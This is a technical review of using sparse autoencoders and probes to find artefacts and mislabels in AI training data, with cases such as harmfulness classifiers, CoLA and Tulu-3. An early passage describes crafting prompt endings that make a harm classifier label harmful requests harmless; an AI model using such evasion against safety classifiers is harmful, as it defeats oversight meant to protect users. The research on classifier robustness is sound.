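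One latent that strongly predicted "harmless" was active on instructions for formatting academic writing, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. But in three of the synthetic datasets, the latent was active on 10–15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real correlation in its training data, presumably a by-product of how the team had generated the prompts.

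After the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, the classifier did worse on several of the synthetic test sets and about the same on the one they called "human". The synthetic test sets evidently shared the artefact, so relying on it had raised the classifier's scores, and an ordinary evaluation on those sets would have hidden the problem.

The team then wrote three endings that strongly activated the latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier labelled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless. A second classifier, trained on the model's raw activations without an SAE, did the same, so the team had used the latent to find a weakness in a classifier that did not rely on latents.

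For comparison, they also looked for weaknesses using only the raw activations, by taking the individual numbers in the activation with the largest coefficients and reading the prompts on which those numbers were high. This suggested endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely fooled either classifier. But this was a weak baseline, because a single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A fairer baseline would be to read the prompts that score highest on the classifier as a whole.

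### Question marks in harmless prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar problem in work they published in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, a post-trained model. They expected a sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation. Their harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and questions.

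One of the latents that best separated Alpaca prompts from HarmBench prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while every HarmBench prompt was an instruction. The formatting also differed in other ways, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well on this data without detecting harm, so the researchers standardised the formatting before the main comparison.

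The dense probe reached an AUC above 0.999 on a test set with unfamiliar prompts and new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). No probe using a single latent could fit even the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed. Smith and colleagues used it to clean the data for both probes, and they presume that the dense probe would otherwise have learned the same formatting differences and done worse on new prompts. They doubt that dense probes alone would have led them to notice the missing questions, although reading the data by hand might have been enough. Counting question marks would also have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to check.

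They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one that will be trained on the data. An artefact is a property of the text, so a developer could inspect a dataset with an existing SAE for Gemma 2 before training a much larger model on it. The team nevertheless gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after this and other disappointing results, but kept SAEs as a tool for tasks such as debugging datasets.

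### A comparison on 113 datasets

Each of these studies examined only one classification problem, so it is unclear whether their results were typical. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with two classes each, for tasks such as recognising spam, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another, and telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They worked mainly with activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

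For each dataset, they ranked the latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a small neural network, a decision-tree method, and regression on compressed activations.

When comparing so many methods, the best test score can be due to chance. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, so the change in test AUC measured how much the SAE probes would help the practitioner.

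SAE probes did not improve results on average. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, but SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. On eight datasets with altered test texts, SAE probes often did worse.

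Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for probes on SAE latents on some of their data, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using these highest values raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token, and when the researchers let those probes use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

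SAE probes are at a serious disadvantage when classifying text because the SAE has already discarded part of the activation. This loss matters less for finding artefacts, since a latent can be a mediocre classifier and still lead a researcher to the right pattern.

### Full stops and disputed grammar

One of the 113 datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. Latent 105150 alone separated them with an AUC of 0.82, and it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the last token was more often a full stop in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. A detector trained on this dataset could therefore do well without learning anything about how people and ChatGPT write. The researchers did not establish the cause of the difference, but it looks like an artefact, since trimming the two groups differently would produce it.

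The method was well suited to finding this pattern because it read only the last token. It would detect an artefact in the middle of a text only if the model carried information about it forward to that token.

The other case concerned wrong labels, which are a fault in the dataset but not an artefact in its text. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Latent 369585, from an SAE with about a million latents, was active on ungrammatical text and predicted CoLA's labels with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers read the sentences that activated the latent but were labelled acceptable. Many looked ungrammatical, including "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

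To estimate how many CoLA labels were wrong, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were asked to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences. Their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators had found a 13% disagreement when they compared their labels with the majority view of five linguistics PhD students.

The 25% is probably too high as an error rate. According to an earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels, the three models were prompted to accept a sentence only if both its grammar and its punctuation were correct. CoLA's labels concern acceptability, so the models were applying a stricter standard. Kantamneni and Engels also report that the results depended on the wording of the prompt. People also disagree about such sentences without anyone having made a mistake. For *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, the majority vote of human annotators matched the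 published labels on only 79.5% of the 200 sentences checked.

The latent can also activate on correct sentences. One of the five sentences labelled acceptable that activated it most was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". This is good English, though rather literary, so the latent may respond to unusual word order as well as to errors.

### Whether a simple probe finds the same faults

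Kantamneni and colleagues at first believed that only an SAE could have revealed these problems. Neel Nanda, a co-author, then suggested checking this with a logistic regression on raw activations. The regression also defines a direction, so researchers can interpret it as they would a latent, by running other text through the model and listing the tokens that score highest along that direction.

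They did this for the AI-versus-human probe with more than 2.5 million tokens from the Pile. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. The list also included the letter "Q" and the marker that begins each text, so it still needed some interpretation. For CoLA, they compared the sentences that the probe most confidently classified as unacceptable with their labels. These included "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and the same sentence about tobacco. Anyone with a labelled dataset and access to a model's activations could have found both faults without an SAE.

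One of three replies to this objection is that the CoLA latent handled the disputed labels better. Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on the sentences where the label from the three models differed from CoLA's, and it matched the models' label much more often than logistic regression did. A probe trained on CoLA's labels learns some of their errors, but a classifier based on one latent has too few adjustable parameters to fit them.

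However, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate where the models and CoLA agreed. If a quarter of the labels are in dispute, a three-point gain on the disputed sentences is offset by a one-point loss on the rest. The latent is therefore useful for finding sentences that a person should recheck, but its classifications should not replace the labels.

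Another reply is that a probe gives only one direction, which mixes everything that separates the two groups. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that reading the probe might fail if the artefact were only the second or third most important difference, whereas a ranked list of latents would show it as a separate entry. Datasets can differ in several ways at once, as the HarmBench and Alpaca prompts did in at least two kinds of formatting as well as in harmfulness. But Kantamneni and Engels did not test their belief that the probe might fail in such cases. A probe user could also correct the first artefact, retrain the probe and look again.

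The last argument for using latents is convenience. Neuronpedia already had examples and descriptions of the latents, so Kantamneni and Engels found the faults considerably more easily with them. This advantage disappears for a model without a published SAE.

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what the comparison shows. Marks argued that a probe is an ordinary classifier if people use only its predictions, but is arguably an interpretability method if they examine its direction to learn about the data. On that view, the success of logistic regression is evidence against SAEs in particular, not against inspecting activations.

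Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds in *Position* (2025). They accept that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept researchers have already chosen, but argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody has specified. An artefact in a labelled dataset is one such concept, because the researcher knows the label but not the artefact. They add that an unreliable latent does less harm here, since researchers can check the pattern directly in the text once they have a name for it. The distinction is useful, but the two faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found by reading a simple probe were also unknown beforehand.

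Methods that look only at the text are also alternatives to interpretability features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied post-training data consisting of 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring solutions that models had written during reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on the solutions and found latents that separated the two groups, but most of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the high-scoring solutions put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-scoring ones. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.75 on new solutions.

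The researchers also tried a published SAE trained on ordinary text. None of its latents separated the groups well enough to meet their threshold, so a search with that SAE could easily have missed a difference that word counts revealed. The threshold was strict, though, and the results come from single runs.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read samples of a dataset and propose patterns as small programs, such as a test for the word "never". It keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another, then edits each pattern out of individual texts to test whether a trained classifier's predictions change. Of ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. An artefact in the data may therefore affect one model but not another, which a ranking of latents cannot show. A program is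 also easier to run over a large dataset than an SAE. But the method can find only patterns that the language model notices and a short program can test.

### Wrong descriptions and missed cases

A ranking is only useful if the researcher correctly understands the latents at the top, and automatic labels are a poor guide. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the best latent for each dataset in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Several did not match what the latent was evidently responding to:

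| Task | What the latent tracked | Automatic label | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human text | Punctuation at the end | "statistical or numerical data and measurements" | 0.82 |
| Whether a place is in Italy | Italian subjects | "names of researchers and scientific authors" | 0.99 |
| News topic (three datasets) | Length of the text | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.99 |

Someone who read only the latents' labels would have misjudged all three. The Italian latent would have looked like evidence of an artefact, although it matched the task almost perfectly. The punctuation latent would have raised suspicion, but the researcher would have looked for numbers instead of punctuation. In the news datasets, a latent that tracked length separated the classes almost perfectly, so a classifier could have succeeded without using the topic.

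A correctly described latent can still miss many cases. In one dataset, latent 122774 detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. A latent for another phrase, "control group", also failed in French, German and Spanish. Kantamneni and Engels attributed the failures to the SAEs' training data, which was mainly English.

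Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had found the opposite with their bioweapons prompts. On a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, their classifier scored 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. That classifier combined many latents from an SAE whose training data was 90% biology, so it did not depend on any one latent activating on a phrase in every language. Someone using a single latent to find cookie notices in multilingual text might find the English notices but miss the French ones.

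## Searching unlabelled text for unexpected features

A pretraining corpus has no labels that split it into two groups, so a researcher needs another way to rank artefacts first. The researcher can compare two versions of the corpus. Within a single version, they can look for properties that occur together surprisingly often, or cluster the documents and check for clusters of junk. These searches compare whole documents, whereas an SAE gives a separate set of values for every token.

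### From tokens to documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn each document into one row of numbers. They run the document through a language model, which they call the reader, and compute every latent at every token. The row contains the highest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the document:

*v*_i = max_t *z*_i(*t*),

where *z*_i(*t*) is the value of latent *i* at token *t*. For many purposes they simplify this further and record only whether the latent was active at all. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE from Goodfire that has 65,536 latents, 61,521 of them labelled. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the text.

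The maximum hides how much of a document has the property. Suppose a latent responds to garbled text, and consider three pages of 1,000 tokens each:

| Page | Maximum | Mean | Share of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One garbled token with value 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.1% |
| All tokens garbled, each with value 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Clean French, with 16 accented letters at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 1.6% |

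The page with one bad token has the same maximum activation as the page that is beyond repair. Their means differ, but the page with one bad token has the same mean as the clean French page. The share of active tokens makes the French page look worse than the page with one bad token, because it doesn't account for the strength of each activation. A developer would do best to record both the maximum and the share, since a high maximum shows that a page needs attention and the share shows whether to repair or delete it.

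Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of these summaries on post-training data. Their documents were transcripts, about 50,000 tokens long, of a model learning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They summarised each latent by its presence, maximum, mean or sum, and looked for latents that changed during training. The sum produced the highest proportion of findings that held up in later tests, but the researchers kept all four summaries because they picked out different latents.

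### Comparing two datasets

To compare datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. A language model relabels up to 200 latents with the largest differences, using ten documents that activate each latent and ten that do not. It then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses, such as "these responses use more tables". Finally, a language model judge checks every document for each hypothesised property. The judge does not use the SAE, so this step catches latents with misleading labels.

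In both baselines, a language model read responses to the same prompt and listed the differences, which the researchers then either summarised or clustered. They also ran a simpler test on datasets with known differences, using film descriptions of different genres and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top latents' match to the true difference averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5, which read the two datasets and described the main difference, scored 0.90 and 0.78. An SAE therefore adds little when the difference is obvious to a reader.

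The method did better on a less obvious difference, and this result is the most relevant to artefacts. The researchers compared responses from ten chat models to 1,000 prompts. Malformed characters were much more common in the responses of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a gap of 35.4 percentage points to the next model according to the judge. Neither baseline's list of valid differences included the malformed characters, although both included the model's frequent tables and summaries.

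The paper does not establish where the bad characters came from. Its printed example, "Ŏ0e2", is probably itself a typesetting error. LaTeX, which typesets most such papers, treats \u as a command for a curved accent, so it would print the code \u00e2 much like this. That code stands for "â", which appears when a program misreads the first byte of a curly quotation mark or a non-breaking hyphen. GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have written ordinary punctuation that another program garbled when the researchers collected the responses.

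The SAE method used 3.5 million tokens to generate hypotheses about the ten models, while the baselines used 25.3 and 27.5 million. Most of this difference arises because the SAE method processes each response once, whereas the baselines reread it for every comparison. With only two datasets, the baselines used about twice as many tokens as the SAE method. In that setting, the SAE hypotheses covered about as many of the distinctive responses as the baseline hypotheses, or slightly fewer. Comparing a corpus before and after cleaning would also involve only two datasets, so a twofold difference in tokens is the more realistic expectation.

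### Properties that occur together

An artefact can also show up as an odd pairing within one dataset, for example if all the French documents contain emojis. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))] ÷ (−ln *P*(*i*, *j*)).

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of documents that activate latent *i*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share that activate both. The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. If two latents each appear in 2% of documents, they would appear together by chance in 0.04%. If they appear together in 1.5%, their NPMI is 0.86.

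The labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, and many high-scoring pairs are trivial, such as "dog" with "pet". The researchers therefore compare the labels using dense embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) and keep only pairs with dissimilar labels. They also discard latents whose labels describe only formatting, grammar or common words. This second filter is sensible for studying topics, but a search for artefacts should omit it because it could discard the latents for stray tags and menu separators.

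One test of the method used ten artificial documents planted among 990 from the Pile. The planted patterns included Croatian text with many emojis and explanations of baseball rules in slang. Pairs that matched the planted patterns appeared among the high-scoring pairs. A language model that read the same documents found the patterns only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents. In a larger test with 10,000 documents, 0.5% of which were planted, the language model read batches of 1,000 and noticed the Croatian pattern in two of the ten batches. It noticed each planted pattern at least once, so repeated reading would also have worked, but each pattern would have been one of up to 100 suggestions.

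The researchers then searched 5,000 ordinary documents from the Pile, so this result does concern pretraining data. Latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software because the Pile includes many pages from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Latents for biography occurred with latents for categories because the Pile's Wikipedia articles still contain the category lines from the foot of the page. Those lines are arguably an artefact, because they help organise the site and interrupt the prose.

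Jiang and colleagues report that a language model failed to discover pairings similar to the SAE's. However, the model's list for the Pile pairs places with lines such as "Category:Mountains", programming with a question-and-answer format, and source code with licence notices. When a judge checked the pairs, the SAE's tended to be more strongly associated, but both methods found the same kinds of artefact in this sample.

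### The source of "I hope it is correct"

The most complete example of this search uses post-training data. Tulu-3 is an open chat model made by training Llama 3.1 8B on example prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these examples and looked for pairs of latents with one active in the prompt and the other in the response. They found that latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX notation in prompts occurred with latents for hope in responses. They then read the examples and saw that answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

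They then investigated whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit and what triggered it. Further searches of the data suggested five prompt features that might be responsible. They had a language model write new problems that varied these features, for example by splitting a problem into several parts or adding a named character. Tulu-3 tended to produce the phrase when a mathematics problem had several parts and involved a character. It also did so on some programming problems with these features, even though the original pattern concerned mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the same base model, never produced it.

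Jiang and colleagues found the source of the phrase in the Tulu-3 paper. A language model had generated the data, and its instructions included the phrase as part of the required format. It is unclear whether the developers meant Tulu-3 to learn the phrase.

The case shows that a model can learn a harmless-looking formatting rule and apply it to a new subject. It is weaker evidence that finding the rule requires an SAE. The researchers' language model baseline missed the pattern, but they did not try counting repeated sentences in the responses, which would probably have exposed a fixed phrase quickly. The latents were more useful for connecting the phrase to a type of prompt, because a program cannot easily identify prompts with several parts by matching strings.

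### Clustering and retrieval

Jiang and colleagues cluster documents by the latents they share. For each pair of documents, they divide the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. MinHash estimates the same ratio for runs of words. A standard algorithm then groups similar documents. Because the latents have labels, a researcher can first restrict the comparison to a theme, such as writing style or formatting.

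Dense embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time. SAE latents related to reasoning grouped them by how they were written, for example with "First" and "Then". As a check, a judge assigned each solution to a cluster using only descriptions of the clusters. The judge chose the original cluster for 55–75% of the solutions in each SAE cluster and 42–98% in each dense embedding cluster, so the SAE clusters were not clearly more accurate. Neither method recovered the known emotions in a set of tweets.

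The researchers also divided documents from the Pile into 50 clusters. One SAE cluster consisted of programming test files and boilerplate code, and one dense-embedding cluster consisted of metadata files from the game engine Unity. Both kinds of file are candidates for cleaning, and the Unity cluster shows that dense embeddings can also isolate machine-made text.

To retrieve documents with a given property, the program finds latents whose labels resemble a description of the property, has a language model select and rank them, and scores each document by a weighted sum of their values. This suits properties that a text has but doesn't mention. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned chatbot responses about repetition, whereas the latents returned responses that repeated themselves, such as one that kept returning to "de la peur et de la peur". A latent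 for repetition might also detect the loops that OCR models produce, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The researchers measured retrieval by average precision. For each relevant document in the ranking, they calculated the share of documents up to and including it that were relevant, then averaged these shares. If the only two relevant documents are ranked first and fourth, the average precision is (1 + ½) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The strongest baseline had a language model write example phrases for each query, then used dense embeddings to search for similar texts. On 10,000 documents from the Pile, this baseline averaged 0.446 over all queries, and the SAE averaged 0.443. Merging the two rankings raised the average to 0.530, so each method found relevant documents that the other ranked low.

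The averages hide large differences between queries. The SAE scored 0.448 against the baseline's 0.101 for disclaimers and liability notices, which are often boilerplate, but 0.197 against 0.759 for questions about programming. Another query was for pop-up advertisements in the middle of unrelated text, a typical extraction artefact, and its result was not among the three largest gains or the three largest losses. Dense embeddings also take less compute, so an SAE is worth the extra compute mainly for properties that similar wording does not reveal.

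### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and comparing datasets and looking for odd pairings are both tasks of this kind. To find out what makes people click on a headline, for example, a researcher needs a list of candidate concepts to test. An SAE supplies a list long enough to include specific concepts and short enough to search. In the group's own earlier work on such questions, SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model.

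In this argument, a familiar concept still counts as "unknown" if the researcher could not have said in advance that it was the answer. Many artefacts are unknown in this sense. For example, developers know about cookie notices, but may not know that a particular extractor keeps them on Dutch news sites.

Jiang and colleagues used a judge to check each finding directly in the text, which protects against false findings but not against missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for an artefact, the artefact never reaches the list of findings, so a short list is not evidence that the corpus is clean.

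Yan and colleagues tested whether discoveries are useful as well as plausible. They gave language models one sample from early in the Diplomacy training and one from late, and asked which came later. They then asked again with a hypothesis, such as "the model increasingly adopts an imperial persona". Hypotheses from single latents significantly improved the answers in 9 of 20 cases, those from groups of related latents in 26 of 29, and those a language model had written from summaries in 3 of 14.

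This comparison favours SAEs for finding artefacts. The SAE processed the original transcripts, but the language model was given summaries of summaries, which are unlikely to preserve garbled characters. The SAE therefore found small, local patterns such as corrupted text and switches of language, while the language model described broad changes in strategy.

People found some of the discoveries hard to use. In a study with 32 volunteers, giving people the hypothesis that corrupted text became more common during training lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points. The researchers point out that short samples often lack the behaviour and that some features are hard for people to recognise. Each hypothesis was also tested on only five pairs of samples, so the exact figure is unreliable. The result suggests that knowing about a rare artefact did not help people judge individual samples,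 but it does not show that the latents failed to detect corrupted text.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested whether discovery requires an SAE, using a system that predicts the outcomes of clinical trials. SAE latents detected 58 attributes reasonably well, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size and 5 for the individual numbers in the model's activations. This supports using SAEs over individual activation values, but the results don't show how SAEs compare with MLP neurons, which some researchers now consider readable, or with a language model that reads the text.

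### What a dictionary covers

One limit on what a search can find is the number of latents in the SAE. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with planted documents using a smaller reader, Gemma 2 2B. With an SAE of about 16,000 latents, they found none of the planted patterns, probably because the SAE often lacked the relevant latents. For example, no label contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". With about 65,000 latents, they found some of the patterns, along with much more noise. In the retrieval tests, using an SAE with more latents helped more than using a larger reader.

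The SAE's training text matters as well. Goodfire trained its SAE on a million chatbot conversations, in which page menus and OCR errors are presumably rare. The influence of this chat data was visible in the Pile results, where two of the SAE clusters had descriptions such as "Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs", although the Pile is not a collection of chat prompts. When the judge saw only the descriptions, it correctly assigned none of the documents from one of these clusters and a third of those from the other. The clusters may have contained fragments left by faulty extraction, but their descriptions did not suggest it.

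Goodfire also removed many latents related to harmful content, which may explain why the SAE did badly on a query for sexually explicit text. Because of such omissions, a corpus may contain some kind of text even if the SAE finds none. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents, so a second SAE might reveal an artefact that the first one missed.

Jiang and colleagues found that labels written for chat data described the latents about equally well on the Pile and on biology abstracts, but they tested only latents active in more than 10% of the documents. Most artefacts are much rarer, and their latents could be less reliable. The safest choice for cleaning web text would be an SAE trained on unfiltered web pages, because a filtered corpus would contain few examples of the junk the SAE needs to represent.

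### Searches of pretraining corpora

The analysis of samples from the Pile, with at most 10,000 documents each, appears to be the closest published work to an SAE search for unexpected features in a pretraining corpus. The researchers found category lines and boilerplate code, but they were testing a general tool and did not set out to find artefacts or clean the data.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) used far more pretraining text, but treated the SAE's latents as topics. The SAE was trained on 240 million short sections from Wikipedia and another 240 million from C4. It received one dense embedding for each section of up to ten sentences, which avoids combining values across tokens. However, a single vector for several sentences may not reflect one broken character. The sections also consisted of consecutive sentences, so most menus and tables would have been missing.

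The main alternative to an SAE is a language model that reads the corpus directly. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), a language model reads samples of pretraining data, checks the faults it finds against a shared list and adds any new ones. Its instructions mention HTML, metadata, duplicates and encoding errors, so the search starts from some familiar artefacts, but the model can add others. It also describes each fault in plain language, which avoids the risk of mislabelling a latent. An SAE's advantage is that it measures every latent in the same way on every document, so it can count a pattern even if no single page looks odd. Comparing the two methods on the same web corpus would show whether that advantage justifies the extra work.

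### A web corpus before and after extraction

Comparing one corpus before and after text extraction would be a good test, because both versions contain the same pages. A researcher could sample 100,000 pages and prepare two texts from each. The "before" text would keep everything a visitor could see but leave out the HTML tags, because otherwise the largest differences would be in latents for HTML. The "after" text would be the extractor's output.

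The same reader would process both texts, and the researcher would count the pages on which each latent was active. Suppose a latent for navigation menus was active on 30,000 pages only before extraction, on 2,000 both before and after, and on 500 only after. Its frequency would fall from 32% to 2.5%. The extractor probably missed a menu on the 2,000 pages. On the 500, it may have created something that looks like a menu, for instance by running the cells of a table together.

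Differences in page length would distort these counts. Suppose a latent activates at random on one token in 10,000. If extraction shrinks the average page from 5,000 tokens to 1,000, the share of pages on which the latent activates falls from 39% to about 10%, even though the latent is unrelated to extraction. Using the share of active tokens instead would correct for length, but every latent for prose would then appear to increase, because prose makes up more of each page once the menus are gone.

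The researcher could avoid both distortions by marking each token in the "before" text as kept or removed, then comparing how often each latent is active on the two kinds of token. Latents that are much more active on removed tokens would describe what the extractor cuts. Where these latents are active on kept tokens, they would point to text that the extractor failed to cut. The researcher would still need the separate "after" text to find faults that the extractor introduces.

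A large difference could mean that the extractor is deleting useful content as well as junk. If latents for tables, captions or computer code fell sharply, someone would have to read examples before changing any rule. The comparison would also miss faults that extraction doesn't fix. Mojibake that appears in both versions of a page, for example, would produce no difference, so the researcher would have to look for it within the "after" text by clustering or by searching for unexpected pairs.

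At 5,000 tokens per page, the "before" text of the sample would come to 500 million tokens. Running the first 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers over a whole corpus would take roughly a fifth of the computation needed to train a model of that size on the same text. A sample is therefore the practical choice for finding unexpected features, but an artefact that affects one page in 100,000 would appear in it about once, which is too rare to stand out.

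## Testing whether a feature marks an artefact

Searching a dataset produces candidates, which are latents whose examples look like garbled text, page menus or some other artefact. Calling such a latent an artefact feature can mean four different things. For the Pythia-70M latent that GPT-4o-mini labelled as responding to encoding errors, the claims would be that:

- the latent is active on encoding errors;
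- it is active on little else;
- Pythia-70M uses it to predict text;
- the errors were in the corpus that Pythia-70M learned from, and not just in the text that researchers used to train the SAE or inspect its latents.

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the purpose. A filter works as long as the latent is active on errors and on little else, even if the model does not use it. Editing a model to remove an unwanted behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the latent. Drawing conclusions about an unpublished corpus requires evidence of where the errors came from.

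### Precision and sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of artefacts that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are artefacts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations built from known features, reports both measures for an SAE's latents. It counts a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. On real text, a researcher can set a higher threshold, which usually raises precision and lowers sensitivity.

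Precision also depends on how common the artefact is. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million documents (0.1%) are faulty, and a detector flags 90% of the faulty ones. If it also flags 0.5% of the clean documents, false alarms outnumber the faulty documents it catches by more than five to one.

| Documents tested | False alarm rate | Faulty documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
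| 10 million, 0.1% faulty | 0.5% | 9,000 | 49,950 | 15% |
| 10 million, 0.1% faulty | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |
| 2,000, half of them faulty | 0.5% | 900 | 5 | 99% |

In general,

precision = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *a*(1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *p* the share of documents that are faulty and *a* the false alarm rate. A detector with 99% precision on a balanced test set can therefore be wrong about most of what it flags in a corpus. The same applies to good conventional detectors. Reflection AI's figures for its OCR loop detector imply that about 0.55% of the pages in its test contained a loop. If loops were a tenth as common, the detector's precision would fall from 89.5% to about 46%.

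Showing that a detector has a very low false alarm rate takes many clean documents. If it raises no false alarms on *n* clean documents, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. False alarms are also more likely on longer documents. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 200,000, and the detector flags any document with an active token, it will flag about 0.5% of clean documents that are 1,000 tokens long.

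A researcher can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged documents. Two hundred would give an estimate within about five percentage points. Sensitivity is much harder to measure this way. In the example with a 0.5% false alarm rate, the 9.9 million unflagged documents include 1,000 faulty ones, so a person would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Researchers therefore usually measure sensitivity on text they have made for the purpose.

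### Generated text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short passages that activated a latent and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. Their score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. They did not show GPT-4.1-mini the latent's automatic label. In early trials, showing the labels made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

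The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages they should have detected, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

The new passages might have failed to activate the latents because they were poor imitations of the real examples. Human judges checked this by comparing passages with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures were due to the latents rather than poor imitation.

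Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive wherever a more specific one is active. A larger SAE is more likely to have a latent for a rare artefact, but any one latent is more likely to miss some instances of it.

The study has two limits that matter for artefacts. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the examples to about 21 tokens. The results therefore do not cover the rarest artefacts or those that depend on long passages. The new passages also imitate text that already activates the latent, so a latent that detected only English cookie notices could get a perfect score. The "living room" latent similarly worked well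 until researchers translated the phrase.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to test latents and neurons against their automatic labels. Clarity measures whether the latent activates more on passages that a language model writes from the label than on ordinary passages. Responsiveness measures whether the latent activates more on natural passages that contain the labelled property than on those that don't, as judged by a language model. Purity is the average precision when those natural passages are ranked by activation. Faithfulness measures the latent's effect on the model's output.

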